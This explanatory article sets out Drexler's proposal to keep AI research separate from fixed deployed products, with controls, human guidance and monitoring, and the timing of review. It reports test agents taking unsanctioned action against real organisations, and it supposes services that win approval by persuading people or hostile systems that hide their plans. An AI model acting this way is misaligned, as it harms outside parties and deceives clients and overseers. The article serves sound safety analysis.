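# Separating AI research and development from deployed AI applications as a safety principle

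## What it means to develop an AI system and to deploy it

Separating AI research and development from deployed AI applications is a proposed safety principle. Under it, people supervise the process that improves AI systems, and deployed systems are stable products that do not improve themselves. The fullest statement of the principle is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written by K. Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected AI to grow into "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources and that together could do any work people wanted, including building more services. He contrasted this with the older expectation of a self-modifying agent, a single system that pursues goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better. He preferred the services largely because engineers can test a product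 that does not change.

Development here means the research, design, training and testing that produce or change an AI system. A deployed system is one that somebody uses for real tasks, and the user may well work for the company that built it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of a workshop that included staff of leading AI companies, that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. This is usually called internal deployment. Such a model is both a deployed system and a development tool, so the boundary between development and deployment is not the same as the boundary between the company and the public.

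### A translation model, from training to use

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system as one or more models together with other parts, such as a user interface or a filter that blocks harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has used the model GPT-5.

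The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of such a system into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, integration into a system, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap and developers go back and forth between them. Translation, Drexler's own example of a safe service, is a convenient example to follow because the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation researchers built a set of translation models.

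The team started with Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose models that Google had already pre-trained, in versions with roughly 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which software runs a network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more.

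To create the training data, the team then had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 128 candidate translations of each chosen passage, and kept the best according to an automatic quality score. For languages with little text available, the team used human translations instead. Preparing this data did not change the new model's weights. They changed during supervised fine-tuning, when the software compared the model's output with the example translations over 200,000 steps and adjusted the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the examples. Engineers can choose which weights change and when. In this case, the researchers held constant the part of the network that turns fragments of words into numbers, because preliminary experiments had suggested that this helped with unfamiliar languages and scripts.

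The weights changed again during reinforcement learning. The model produced its own translations, five automatic scorers graded them, and the software adjusted the weights to make high-scoring output more likely.

The team then tested the result without changing the weights. On the automatic tests, the largest model's average error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and scores improved in all 55 language pairs. Professional translators then marked errors by hand in ten pairs. They mostly confirmed the gain, but they found no improvement in translations into German, and translation from Japanese into English had become worse (13.4 against 11.6 for the unmodified Gemma, where lower is better) because the new model mangled names. The automatic scores had not shown this problem. Google released the models anyway and published the fault along with them. Release decisions are usually made this way,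 by somebody who looks at mixed results and judges that they are good enough.

Turning the model into a service takes more work, but no more training. A company might add a text box, a filter, and a standard instruction that tells the model which language to translate into. When a customer pastes in a paragraph, the computer passes it through the network and returns a translation. In this arrangement, the weights stay the same from the first customer to the millionth. If customers send in corrections, these stay in a log until a developer uses them.

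Developers can change a deployed model's weights through updates. They collect complaints and usage data, fine-tune a copy of the model, test the copy, and replace the old model with it. A deployed system that changes only in this way is a fixed product. However, fixed weights do not guarantee a fixed system, because developers also keep products current by connecting the model to a database of recent facts, and a new entry can alter the output without changing any weights. The original developer also does not always control the weights. TranslateGemma is an open model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and Google cannot recall the copies.

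### Training a model and running it

The distinction between development and deployment depends on the difference between training a model, which changes its weights, and running it, which uses them and which engineers call inference. The difference is easy to overlook because people learn as they work; a translator, for example, improves over a year on the job. Drexler asks his readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and we would still call them intelligent, but they would not remember tomorrow what they learned today. An ordinary AI model in use is similar. Similarly, the rewards of reinforcement learning shape a model during training but play no part when it later performs the task.

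Drexler claims that each released version of an AI system "can be a fixed, stable software object", but the technology also allows developers to keep training a system after release, so that its weights change with each day's use. Researchers call this continual learning, and whether competition will push developers towards it is one of the main disputes about the principle.

The quality of a model's work can also vary while its weights stay fixed, depending on how much computation the operator allows. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more computing time.

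### What an agent is

In a 2018 talk that shares its title with the later report, Drexler described a system like the translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. He said it was not an agent, however much it might know about chemistry or human motives. He conceded that nobody has a sharp definition of an agent, but his working definition was a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals and that plans and interacts with the world. The *Singapore Consensus* defines an agent similarly, but adds that it adapts as it works through a task of many steps, with little or no human oversight. Such an agent might create files, take actions on websites, or hand parts of the task to other agents.

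Developers usually make an agent by adding software called scaffolding to a model. The scaffolding gives the model a memory and tools such as a web browser, and lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. The model's weights may be identical to those of a chatbot.

Whether a system is an agent is separate from whether it changes itself. A coding agent can work on a task all day without its weights changing, although the notes in its memory will have grown. A spam filter that retrains every night on its users' complaints changes constantly but does not plan. Drexler objected to agents that contain their own development process, not to agents in general. He counted self-driving cars as agents and expected people to want many more agents.

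### Two pictures of recursive improvement

The argument for expecting such an agent goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he remarked that a sufficiently good machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. His better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

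Good wrote of a machine that designs other machines, so the intelligence explosion he described need not happen inside one system. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, likewise describes successive generations, each of which creates the next. But later writers often pictured a single agent that improves its own code, becomes cleverer, and uses the extra cleverness to improve the code again. Drexler calls the step from "AI improves AI" to "an AI transforms itself" widespread but questionable.

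Drexler's alternative starts from how AI improves now, through a research community whose tools get better. Toner and colleagues list the work involved: thinking of hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code, finding bugs, monitoring training runs, building datasets, and interpreting results. A developer can automate these jobs one at a time. Drexler notes that by 2017, automated searches were already finding network designs that beat earlier ones, within limits that people had set. The translation model is a small example of AI helping to make better AI without any system rewriting itself. Gemini wrote much of its training data, and other models graded its output. One of those graders was the base model from the same stage of training, instructed to flag unnatural phrasing.

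Recursive improvement is a loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. This loop can run inside a self-modifying agent or across the research community. A self-modifying agent improves itself, so its changes don't have to go through anyone else. In the research community, improvements spread through new methods, datasets, tools and released versions, each of which a person could inspect before the next project uses it.

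A person may not actually inspect it, however. Drexler thought that the distributed loop could also become extremely fast. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the present use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others find it about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines "recursive self-improvement" as full automation of the process, with no need for human intervention. By that definition, a loop of many separate tools would qualify once people were no longer involved, even if no single system modified itself. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, reports that AI research has not reached that point, because although AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, people still set the research priorities and judge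 which results to pursue.

### The three conditions

For the separation to protect anyone, three things have to be true.

1. The product stays fixed in use. It changes only when its developers test and release a new version.
2. Research does not act on the outside world. Experiments and half-finished systems have no direct effects on people or on other organisations' computers.
3. People set the direction of research and decide what is released.

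The second condition is narrower than it may look. Google's team had professional translators mark translations, so development was not isolated from the outside world, but nobody relied on those translations for anything. Drexler applied the condition to basic research, meaning work on algorithms, architectures, training methods and research tools. He accepted that building a product for users would often involve the world directly, and would therefore need close human involvement.

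A system can meet any one of these conditions and fail another. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents built on several models. To see what the agents could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An agent can do this without changing any weights, so the first condition can hold while the second fails. In this case the failure came during testing, before there was any question of release.

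The reverse can also happen. Suppose a company lets the weights of its translation service change every night in response to customers' corrections, while its researchers test new designs on computers with no outside connection. The research is well contained, but last month's tests no longer describe the product customers are using. If the managers understood this and chose to sell the service anyway, even the third condition would hold, since people decided what to release.

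The third condition can also fail on its own. An automated laboratory with no link to the outside world might pick its own research goals and issue a new model every week under a rule that nobody reviews. Each model would be frozen on the day it appeared and no experiment would escape the laboratory, but no person would have chosen the direction of the research. The condition can also be only half met. A committee might carefully approve every release but have no say over the research that determines which models it reviews.

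## The case for keeping development and deployment apart

Drexler argues for the separation mostly on engineering grounds. He thinks people can get everything they want from advanced AI without building a self-modifying agent. In his view, the ordinary way of making software, in which developers build a product, test it and then hand it over, is also the safer way. If he is right, developers give up very little for safety. He considers this fortunate, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety measure that does not slow them down.

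### General ability without a general agent

Drexler begins with the services people would use AI for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient, proving a theorem and writing a symphony. None of these services needs all the abilities that the others need. A space agency that orders a spacecraft, for example, does not need the same system to be able to write music.

But people keep wanting new things, so somebody has to be able to supply services that do not exist yet. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new services. A set of development tools can have the ability collectively, with some tools interpreting requests or proposing designs and others training and testing the results. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI),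 the usual name for AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

A self-modifying agent would still have to propose designs, train networks and test them, as separate services would, but inside a single system. Drexler thought that combining the work this way made none of it easier: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He therefore expected separate services to arrive first and to be easier to build. He thought scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions would lead some people to build self-directed agents anyway. But he saw military and economic competition as stronger motives, and competitors want good services, whatever kind of system supplies them.

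### What engineers gain from the separation

An AI product does not need to include the data and tools used to develop it. Building a translation system requires training data, software that adjusts the model's weights, and a set of tests, but a customer who wants a paragraph translated into French needs none of these. Including them would only make the product larger and slower.

Development can also use far more data, computing power and time than any single use of the product could justify. No customer with one paragraph to translate would wait or pay for the kind of training Google's translation team did, but the developer does it once and every later customer benefits.

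Developers can also pool experience from many copies of a product. Drexler's main example is the self-driving car. Manufacturers collect records from the whole fleet, train new software centrally and send it to every car. If a car instead learned from its own experience, as a person does, its progress would be limited by how much its owner drove. When Drexler wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet gathers the equivalent of more than eleven years of continuous driving daily.

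In general, N copies doing similar work gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one copy would need, and each copy's share of the training cost is also 1/N. Pooling reduces the burden of supervision too. The owner of a car that learned alone would soon give up if it asked for advice the first time it met each common situation, but in a fleet of a million, most owners would rarely have to answer. Drexler applies the same reasoning to errors. If engineers correct a new error as soon as one car meets it, any particular car has at most a 1/N chance of meeting it.

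That last result depends heavily on how quickly the engineers work. All copies of a fixed product share the same faults, so a fault that takes a month to correct can affect many cars in that month. Pooling is also an argument for central learning but not necessarily for fixed products, because a company could pool its customers' corrections, retrain overnight and send out new weights every morning without testing them. Only the value of testing might rule this out.

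Drexler thinks testing may be the most important advantage. A test result describes the version that engineers tested, and it stays accurate as long as the product doesn't change. Google's professional translators found that the new model had become worse at translating Japanese into English, which the automatic scores had not shown. That finding took skilled people time to produce, and it would be of little use to customers if the weights in their copy had changed since. Developers can also test a component, such as a vision system, at length and then use it in many products, because they know how it behaves. But a product that doesn't change will also keep any fault the tests missed until somebody notices it.

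### Learning and competence

These advantages depend on a system being able to do expert work without learning at the same time. Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" makes this possibility hard to see. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she cannot yet do much, but we call an expert intelligent because of what he can do, whether or not he is still learning. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine mentions only what the machine can do, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Readers tend to assume that such a machine must also be learning all the time, because capable people usually are.

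A machine learning model can work without learning, and it can learn from records of what other systems did without acting itself. Once one copy has learned something, developers can give it to the other copies by download, whereas every new generation of children has to learn arithmetic from the beginning.

The distinction between competence and learning matters for safety. If competence always came with learning, every highly capable system would change as it worked, and nobody could be sure that it would still behave as it did in testing. Drexler wants people who think about controlling advanced AI to consider systems that are extremely capable and do not change at all.

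Drexler also distinguishes being able to learn any task from being able to do every task. A perfectly general learning method would still need time, data and computing power for each thing it learned. In the talk, he asked what reward a developer could use to train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He did not consider these a single task, so he expected developers to train different systems for them.

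### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Someone could accept all this for translators and cars and still think that recursive improvement is different, because a system that improves AI must eventually improve itself. Drexler starts his reply by arguing that advances in AI will let developers automate more and more human tasks. The parts of AI research that are not yet automated are human tasks, so developers will automate those too. In the talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, telling him that choosing hyperparameters would always need human judgment. Hyperparameters are settings that govern training, such as how far the software adjusts the weights at each step. Drexler answered, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose hyperparameters better than people did.

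Suppose researchers have a tool that designs neural networks. They use it to design the network for a better design tool, test the new tool, and replace the old one with it. The new tool then helps them design a third. AI has improved AI twice, but no tool has altered itself, and the first remains unchanged. Drexler describes this as "stable systems build stable systems". People can test each finished tool before using it to build the next. In Drexler's view, no "self" improves at any point in the process.

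Ordinary development differs less from self-modification than the terms suggest. Drexler notes that people may naturally call a process self-modification if new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to regard the process as happening inside one system. Ordinary development could produce identical code, but it adds a step between building the new version and using it, at which somebody can refuse. The safety of the arrangement depends on whether anyone can refuse and has good grounds for deciding. Drexler thought that people could set the objectives of even very fast research, and watch over it, without taking part in every step.

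He also argues that the usual story of an AI takeover implies a period when systems are very good at AI development but not yet dangerous. In that story, an agent first becomes very good at improving AI, then uses that skill to acquire everything else it needs, including the ability to understand the world and carry out a plan to seize control. By the time systems are that good at AI development, their developers will already have worked with weaker versions and will know how to train them and apply them to particular jobs. The developers would naturally use the new ability to speed up their own research, and would have no compelling reason to seal it inside an opaque agent.

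This order of events is an assumption, and recent experience only partly supports it. People still set the priorities of AI research in July 2026, when AISI's test agents took unsanctioned action against real organisations. That incident fell far short of a takeover, but it suggests that AI systems can act harmfully in the outside world before they can run AI research by themselves.

### Where developers can intervene

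A separate development process lets people shape a system from outside at several points. Drexler (2015) worked out most of these controls in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. The paper assumes a deliberately difficult case in which AI systems have reached the threshold of rapid recursive improvement, nobody can tell what knowledge they contain, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent agent.

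His proposal was to use the systems' own ability to improve AI, but to change what counts as an improvement. MDL stands for minimum description length, which is roughly the number of bits in the shortest set of instructions from which one could rebuild a system. He writes improvement as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure of success) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to produce a new AI that scores better on the measure. If the measure is performance on a range of tasks, the new AI is smarter. But developers can also ask for a smaller one. Drexler suggests using the initial system as both the base and the object, and asking for the shortest version that can still learn a broad range of tasks when somebody teaches it:

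Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that still learns the tasks) → distilled AI

The distilled AI would be an excellent learner that knew almost nothing. The shortest version would leave out vocabulary, for instance, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. The system could not work out the words of Chinese by reasoning alone. Plans for acting in the outside world would also be left out, because a specific plan needs many specific facts, which take up space too.

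Drexler addresses the objection that a hostile system might hide its plans in parts that the tasks require. He says the distilling system could write new, compact parts to do the same work, so nobody would have to understand the old ones before discarding them. This assumes that the distilling system is not itself hostile. If there is any doubt, he suggests returning to a saved copy from before the problem arose and repeating development from there, distilling along the way.

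Developers would then teach each copy of the empty learner a chosen subject, and combine the resulting specialists into useful products. By 2019, Drexler was recommending much the same controls for AI development in general, without assuming such an emergency:

- Developers choose the information that goes into a system. It cannot use facts that it never received and cannot infer.
- They can limit the size of the model, which leaves less room for knowledge that the task does not require.
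- They decide what the system retains. If it starts every job from the same saved state, nothing carries over from one job to the next.
- They can train specialists for narrow tasks and combine them, and test each specialist separately as well as testing the whole.
- They can penalise wasted computation. Drexler jokes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".
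- They can arrange independent checks, in which separately developed systems propose rival designs, review one another's work or try to break it.

These controls are appealing largely because they don't require anyone to understand a network's weights, which are very hard to interpret in modern networks. Starting from a saved state reliably removes anything the system would have kept in its own memory. Restricting information is less reliable, because a system may work out things that nobody told it, and the 2015 paper concedes that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system can work out from informal knowledge of the world. Restricting information would also make some services worse. Drexler wants a translator to know history, chemistry and psychology because it will translate better, so he relies on the narrowness of the task to keep the system safe, and control over its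 knowledge contributes little.

Drexler expects diverse services to provide independent checks more easily than copies of one powerful agent, which might share the same knowledge and objectives and so wrongly agree with each other. But diversity is not guaranteed. One of the automatic graders of Google's translation model was the unmodified model the team had started from, so it may well share the new model's blind spots.

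Drexler repeatedly mentions one check, a model that predicts whether people would approve of a proposed action. Developers could train it on news, fiction, law, advice columns and other records of people judging what others do. He thinks separation would also protect such a model from feedback loops. For example, if an agent could modify its own model of human approval, the model might gradually come to predict approval for whatever the agent was already doing.

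### An engineering design service

Drexler's most detailed example is a service that designs things for people to build. He considers engineering important for its applications, and a good example because people understand relatively well how to divide the work among specialists. He acknowledges in the 2019 report that such a service also fits the classic picture of a risky AI agent. To be useful, the service has to model the physical world, make plans and discuss them with people, and an AI would need the same abilities to manipulate people. Bostrom had warned that even a system that only answered questions might recruit its users as unwitting tools.

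Suppose a manufacturer wants a new aircraft wing. In the design Drexler sketched in 2015 and developed further in 2019, the client describes the requirements to a component that can interpret ordinary language and engineering drawings. A second component turns the conversation into a formal specification of loads, weight, materials and cost, and a third translates the specification back, so that the client learns if the requirements are ambiguous or impossible to meet. A generator then proposes candidate wings, and another component simulates each one and scores it against the specification. The two repeat this until some candidates score well. The service then explains the best designs to the client, who decides whether to build one.

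The controls apply to different parts of this arrangement. The component that talks to the client needs language but does none of the engineering. The generator needs knowledge of aerodynamics and the properties of materials, but not of politics or even of the client's existence. The scoring component checks the generator's work, and rival generators can compete on the same specification. Each component can start every job in the same state, which also makes faults easier to reproduce and correct.

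The developers improve these components elsewhere, using advances in basic research and the pooled experience of many clients, and release new versions after testing. Drexler points out that no component in the service is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world. People are involved throughout, and he does not see this as a drawback, because finding out what the client wants is part of designing a wing.

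The training objective also matters. Let V be the value of the result if the client builds the design, and p the probability that the client accepts the design. If developers train the service to maximise p × V, it can score higher by becoming more persuasive, for instance by understating the costs. If they train it to maximise V alone, being more persuasive does not raise its score. Drexler recommends maximising V alone, but he admits that competition may push suppliers towards p × V, since a company that sells advice makes money when clients like the advice.

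The example also shows how difficult it is to keep a useful service completely fixed. Drexler gives the service a library, where a curating component stores successful designs for later jobs. He describes this in the 2015 paper as a narrow form of cumulative learning, and clients would surely want it. But when the service designs its hundredth wing, it draws on ninety-nine earlier ones, and it may propose something it would not have proposed at release, even though no weights have changed. The library is at least separate from the network and in a standard form that engineers can inspect, and they could empty it if something went wrong.

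### The limits Drexler sets

Drexler says his model is partly a description of how people already develop AI and partly advice to continue the same way. He thinks the advice is practical because people already work this way. That does not guarantee that anyone will follow it, and his safety arguments apply only to developers who do.

He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A comprehensive set of services would include building agents, even dangerous ones. He thought somebody would probably create AGI unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He hoped that by then people would have very capable services for security and strategic advice, which could help them manage such agents. If so, the separation would provide time and tools, but the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent would remain.

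Drexler writes in a section heading that the services model "brings ample risks", and several of these risks are unrelated to agents. People with bad intentions can use good services. A service that helps its customer may threaten somebody else's job, privacy or military security. Companies can also build harmful services that people welcome, as they already do with addictive games. In the talk, Drexler said he worried less about whether organisations could align their AI than about whether the organisations' own goals were good for everyone else.

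Combinations of services are a harder problem for Drexler's argument, because he relies heavily on testing. Services that are individually safe might together behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. Drexler had already conceded in 2015 that his controls could not ensure safety alone, since developers could assemble restricted specialists into a system with practically unrestricted abilities. He also observed that designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on one continuum, because both involve finding means to an end. A service that follows his template exactly could therefore still be dangerous. He recommends testing whole systems as well as their parts, and calls for research into the conditions under which agent-like behaviour emerges.

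### What language models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, he reassessed the report. He thought its general model of AI development fitted events well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected.

Language models supported the distinction between learning and competence, and extended it. They acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, so they learn much about the world without acting in it. Developers had also begun to use language models to write training data and grade other models' output, which fitted his account of how AI would improve AI. He counted the models' ability to predict what people approve of as another success, because it gave developers the kind of predictive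 model he had hoped for.

Other parts of Drexler's argument now looked weaker. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. His question about chemistry, Greek and tennis now had a partial answer, because predicting text teaches a model both chemistry and Greek, though not tennis. He acknowledged that this significantly weakened his claim that one general system would be much more complex to build than a collection of services, though he did not think it settled the matter. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though they added little value. He found it far from reassuring that a language model can play almost any character, including an agent that wants to do harm.

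General models weaken some of Drexler's controls but not others. Developers can still release a general model as a fixed product, start it from the same state for every job, and learn centrally from the experience of all its users. They have much less control over what information the model has, because it has read a large part of everything that people have written. Drexler took the many specialised versions of general models as evidence in his favour, but fine-tuning a model for one task leaves most of its other knowledge in the weights. Testing is also harder. Professional translators can check a reasonable sample of the work of a system that only translates, but nobody can list everything that customers will ask a general model to do.

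Drexler nevertheless kept to his main conclusion. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable arrangement of systems with bounded tasks. Critics have replied that an integrated system that learns on the job would do better work.

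## How engineers are meant to keep control of the direction of research

Developers who build fixed products may still face competitive pressure to remove the human supervision that was supposed to make development safe. If AI systems do most of the research, a company whose staff check every result will fall behind one whose staff don't. In two short sections of his 2019 report, Drexler responds that people do several different jobs in research, and that the jobs that matter most for safety need not slow it down.

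### Basic research and application development

Drexler starts by distinguishing basic research, which produces the parts and tools of AI systems, from application development, which uses them to make something for a user. By 2017, for instance, automated searches had found better rules for adjusting a network's weights during training. Such a rule can lead to a mistranslated contract or a car crash only after somebody has used it to train a translation service or a self-driving car and then put that system to work.

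Recursive improvement happens in basic research, where each new tool can help build the next. Application developers work outside this loop. They build a service from the latest parts and test it, and the research continues however long they take.

In Drexler's view, basic research sets the pace of progress, so the concern that human involvement will slow progress is about basic research. Concerns about harm are usually about applications, because those act on the world. A developer could therefore let basic research run as fast as the computers allow and still take great care over each application.

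He writes that research loops "need not" be directly linked to applications, and so need not directly affect the world. Developers can keep the two separate, but nothing about research guarantees that they will. Separating them was also easier in 2019 than it is now, when AI companies use the language models they sell in their own research. Each new version that comes out of this research is both a research tool and a nearly finished application.

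### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler distinguishes three roles people can have in research. Participation means acting inside the research loop. Guidance means setting objectives for the research and judging its results. Monitoring means watching the research so as to intervene if something looks unsafe.

People participate in the research loop if it can't continue without their input. By this definition, a programmer who writes the code for each experiment is a participant, and so is a manager who must approve each experiment before it starts, even if she is there purely for safety. Drexler regards participation as optional, though people may continue it where they have something to contribute. In 2019 he expected fundamentally new architectures and training methods to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought that people would gradually move from technical work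 towards describing what they wanted and evaluating the results.

Engineers guide the research through feedback. Suppose the research loop produces four new training methods. Application developers try each one on a translation service and a vision system, then report which gave the best results. Those reports can help train the automated research tools, or help the software that manages the research decide which projects get more computing power. Research continues during the trials, and the reports take effect whenever they arrive.

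People monitoring the research would look at the flow of information between research systems, the resources each system uses, and the abilities of the components the research produces. They aim to prevent harm that these products might cause, and can do so while the research runs. If a component looked dangerous, they could withhold it from application developers and let the other research continue.

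Drexler concludes that people can stop participating in research while still guiding and monitoring it. If fully automated basic research becomes possible and people want it, developers can run it at full speed without losing the human roles on which safety may depend.

Drexler's argument about military and business strategy helps explain why he expects people to keep guiding research. Commanders let computers control defensive missiles because a person would react too slowly. Strategy usually changes over months or years, the stakes are higher, and a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also give people excellent options to choose from. Leaders therefore lose little by making the choice themselves, and Drexler expects them to want to keep their authority anyway. Choosing research goals resembles strategy in most of these respects, though the comparison is weaker if research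 moves so quickly that goals become obsolete within a month.

### Close supervision of applications, little of basic research

Drexler wants much more human involvement in applications. One of his case studies is biomedical research. Other writers had imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replies that curing cancer consists of many projects, in which funders, reviewers, physicians, patients and regulators all have a say, and is not a single task that anybody would sensibly give to one system. Laws and institutional rules typically already require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical treatment.

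AI could make this oversight easier, for example by describing each research proposal's likely consequences for people. It could also reduce the number of decisions people need to review. Drexler suggests that a model of human approval will often be able to predict that people would care about a decision, but not whether they would approve. It could refer those decisions to a person and handle the rest itself. As with the aircraft wing, he considers this supervision part of the job, not a delay.

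Drexler wants people to supervise product development closely, but basic research much less. He writes that basic research "could be safe and effective with relatively little human guidance", and elsewhere he calls the need for human intervention in it "minimal". Where AI improves AI, people would set goals from outside and watch the process. "Human-supervised research and development" is therefore a stronger principle than his.

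He thinks this is enough mainly because basic research has no direct effects on the world. He also expects competition to remove research tools that put effort into anything but their task, and he expects people to test each component again when they build an application with it. These two safeguards are weaker, because competition removes only activities that take noticeable effort, and tests of an application may miss a fault that came with one of its components.

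A lot therefore depends on monitoring, but Drexler says little about what it would involve. He treats the kinds of misbehaviour that might arise, and the interventions they would require, as outside his scope. He presumes that people will base their policies on the experience and safety research of the time.

Elsewhere in the report he suggests that if AI systems work by calling on specialised services, an observer can learn a lot from which services a system uses, without understanding its weights. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but if it also uses a service for making neurotoxins, that should trigger a warning. An equivalent warning sign would be harder to define in basic research, because a system that designs neural networks has legitimate reasons to use many of the tools in the laboratory.

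Drexler's reliance on future experience is reasonable up to a point. He notes that small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and that AI developers will likewise have seen weaker systems fail before they build stronger ones. But people gain this experience at human speed. If research runs 25 times faster, they have a twenty-fifth of the time to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Drexler accepts that AI might one day change at an unprecedented speed, and says safety would then depend on "informed caution".

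Nobody has yet tested the argument under the conditions he had in mind. He noted in 2023 that this part of the report was about strongly recursive basic research, which had not yet occurred. AISI found that people were still setting research priorities in November 2026, which suggests that such research had not fully occurred by then either.

### The time that review takes

Drexler gives no figures for how much time oversight takes, but a simple example shows how his argument works. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days. Researchers spend eight days designing a change to a training method, running experiments and analysing the results. A review team then spends two days deciding whether the laboratory should build on the change.

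Now AI systems take over the work and do it 20 times faster. The eight days shrink to 0.4, but the review still takes two, so the whole cycle takes 2.4 days. Research is only about four times faster than before. If the work goes *s* times faster, the formula is:

speed-up = 10 / (8/*s* + 2)

As *s* grows, 8/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 10/2, so research can't become more than five times faster, however fast the work is done. Before automation, the laboratory spent a fifth of its time waiting for reviewers. When the work is 20 times faster, it spends five-sixths of its time waiting, which gives the managers a strong reason to change the arrangement.

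Review inside the loop also rules out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, in which AI's abilities rise without limit before a definite date, as they do in some models. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of recursive improvement, focuses on the "generation time", which is how long one trip round the loop takes. In models that treat improvement as a series of separate cycles, abilities can rise without limit by a definite date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough, however much AI improves in each cycle.

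Suppose that the work in each of the laboratory's cycles takes half as long as in the cycle before, so that it takes eight days, then four, then two. Without review, the laboratory would complete any number of cycles in less than 16 days. With two days of review in every cycle, ten cycles would take about 36 days and a hundred would take about 216.

Forethought thinks real generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero, even without human review. However, a minimum generation time does not guarantee a safe pace, because each cycle might still bring a larger improvement than the last. Even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since it would produce a decade's progress every year.

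Drexler's solution is to move review outside the loop, so that the next cycle starts as soon as the work on the last one is finished. Each cycle then takes 0.4 days, which makes research 25 times faster than it was originally. But reviewers still need two days for each result, and the laboratory completes five more cycles in that time. By the time they reject a change, the laboratory may have built five more on top of it.

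In an intermediate arrangement, the laboratory could run 25 cycles without waiting, which takes ten days, and then pause for two days while reviewers examine the outcome. It would average one cycle every 0.48 days, including the pause. This keeps most of the speed and lets people stop the research before it goes further, though they would have to judge the combined effect of 25 changes in the time they used to spend on one.

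| Arrangement | Average days per cycle | Speed compared with the original | Later cycles completed before a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and review every cycle | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI does the work; people review every cycle before the next starts | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| AI does the work; research pauses for review after every 25 cycles | 0.48 | 21 | Up to 24 |
| AI does the work; people review while research continues | 0.4 | 25 | 5 |

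So Drexler is right that oversight need not slow research, but only if research never has to wait for it. Overseers can then correct a step afterwards but cannot prevent it. If they want to be able to refuse each step before the next one begins, the laboratory in the example will run six times slower than it could.

Moving review outside the loop also doesn't reduce the amount of reviewing. In the original laboratory, one team spent two days out of every ten on review. With a new result every 0.4 days, each taking two days to review, five teams would have to work continuously, doing 25 times as much reviewing per day. If the laboratory kept its single team, four out of five results would go unreviewed.

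### When a late verdict is soon enough

The harm from a verdict that comes two days late depends on what can happen in the meantime. The laboratory loses little if it can undo a change by returning to a saved copy, as Drexler suggests.

Suppose reviewers reject one result in ten. On average, the laboratory completes nine good cycles, then a bad one, and then five more before it learns of the rejection. It throws away the last six, so it has nine good results after six days. A laboratory that waited for every verdict would throw away only the bad cycle, but it would need 24 days to get nine good results. Late review wastes computing power, yet research is still four times faster. Even if reviewers rejected half of all results, the laboratory that didn't wait would still be faster. Competing developers would therefore have good reason to prefer late review, even when they expected many mistakes.

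Some changes are harder to undo. Engineers can delete a flawed testing tool, but they also have to find every result that it wrongly passed. They can't make people forget a dangerous technique once the research has revealed it. Restoring a saved copy could not have reversed the actions that AISI's test agents took against real organisations in July 2026. Judging research late is therefore only good enough if the research stays contained until engineers have judged it.

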